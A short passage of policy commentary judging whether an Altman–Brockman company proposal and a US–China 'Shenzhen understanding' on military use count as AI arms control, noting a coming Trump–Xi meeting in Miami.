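None of these meets the definition of the event. The Altman–Brockman proposal has the right kind of limit, but its parties are companies rather than governments. It would become arms control if Washington and Beijing each required their own companies to respect the same published ceiling. The Shenzhen understanding is between the right parties but limits only military use. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
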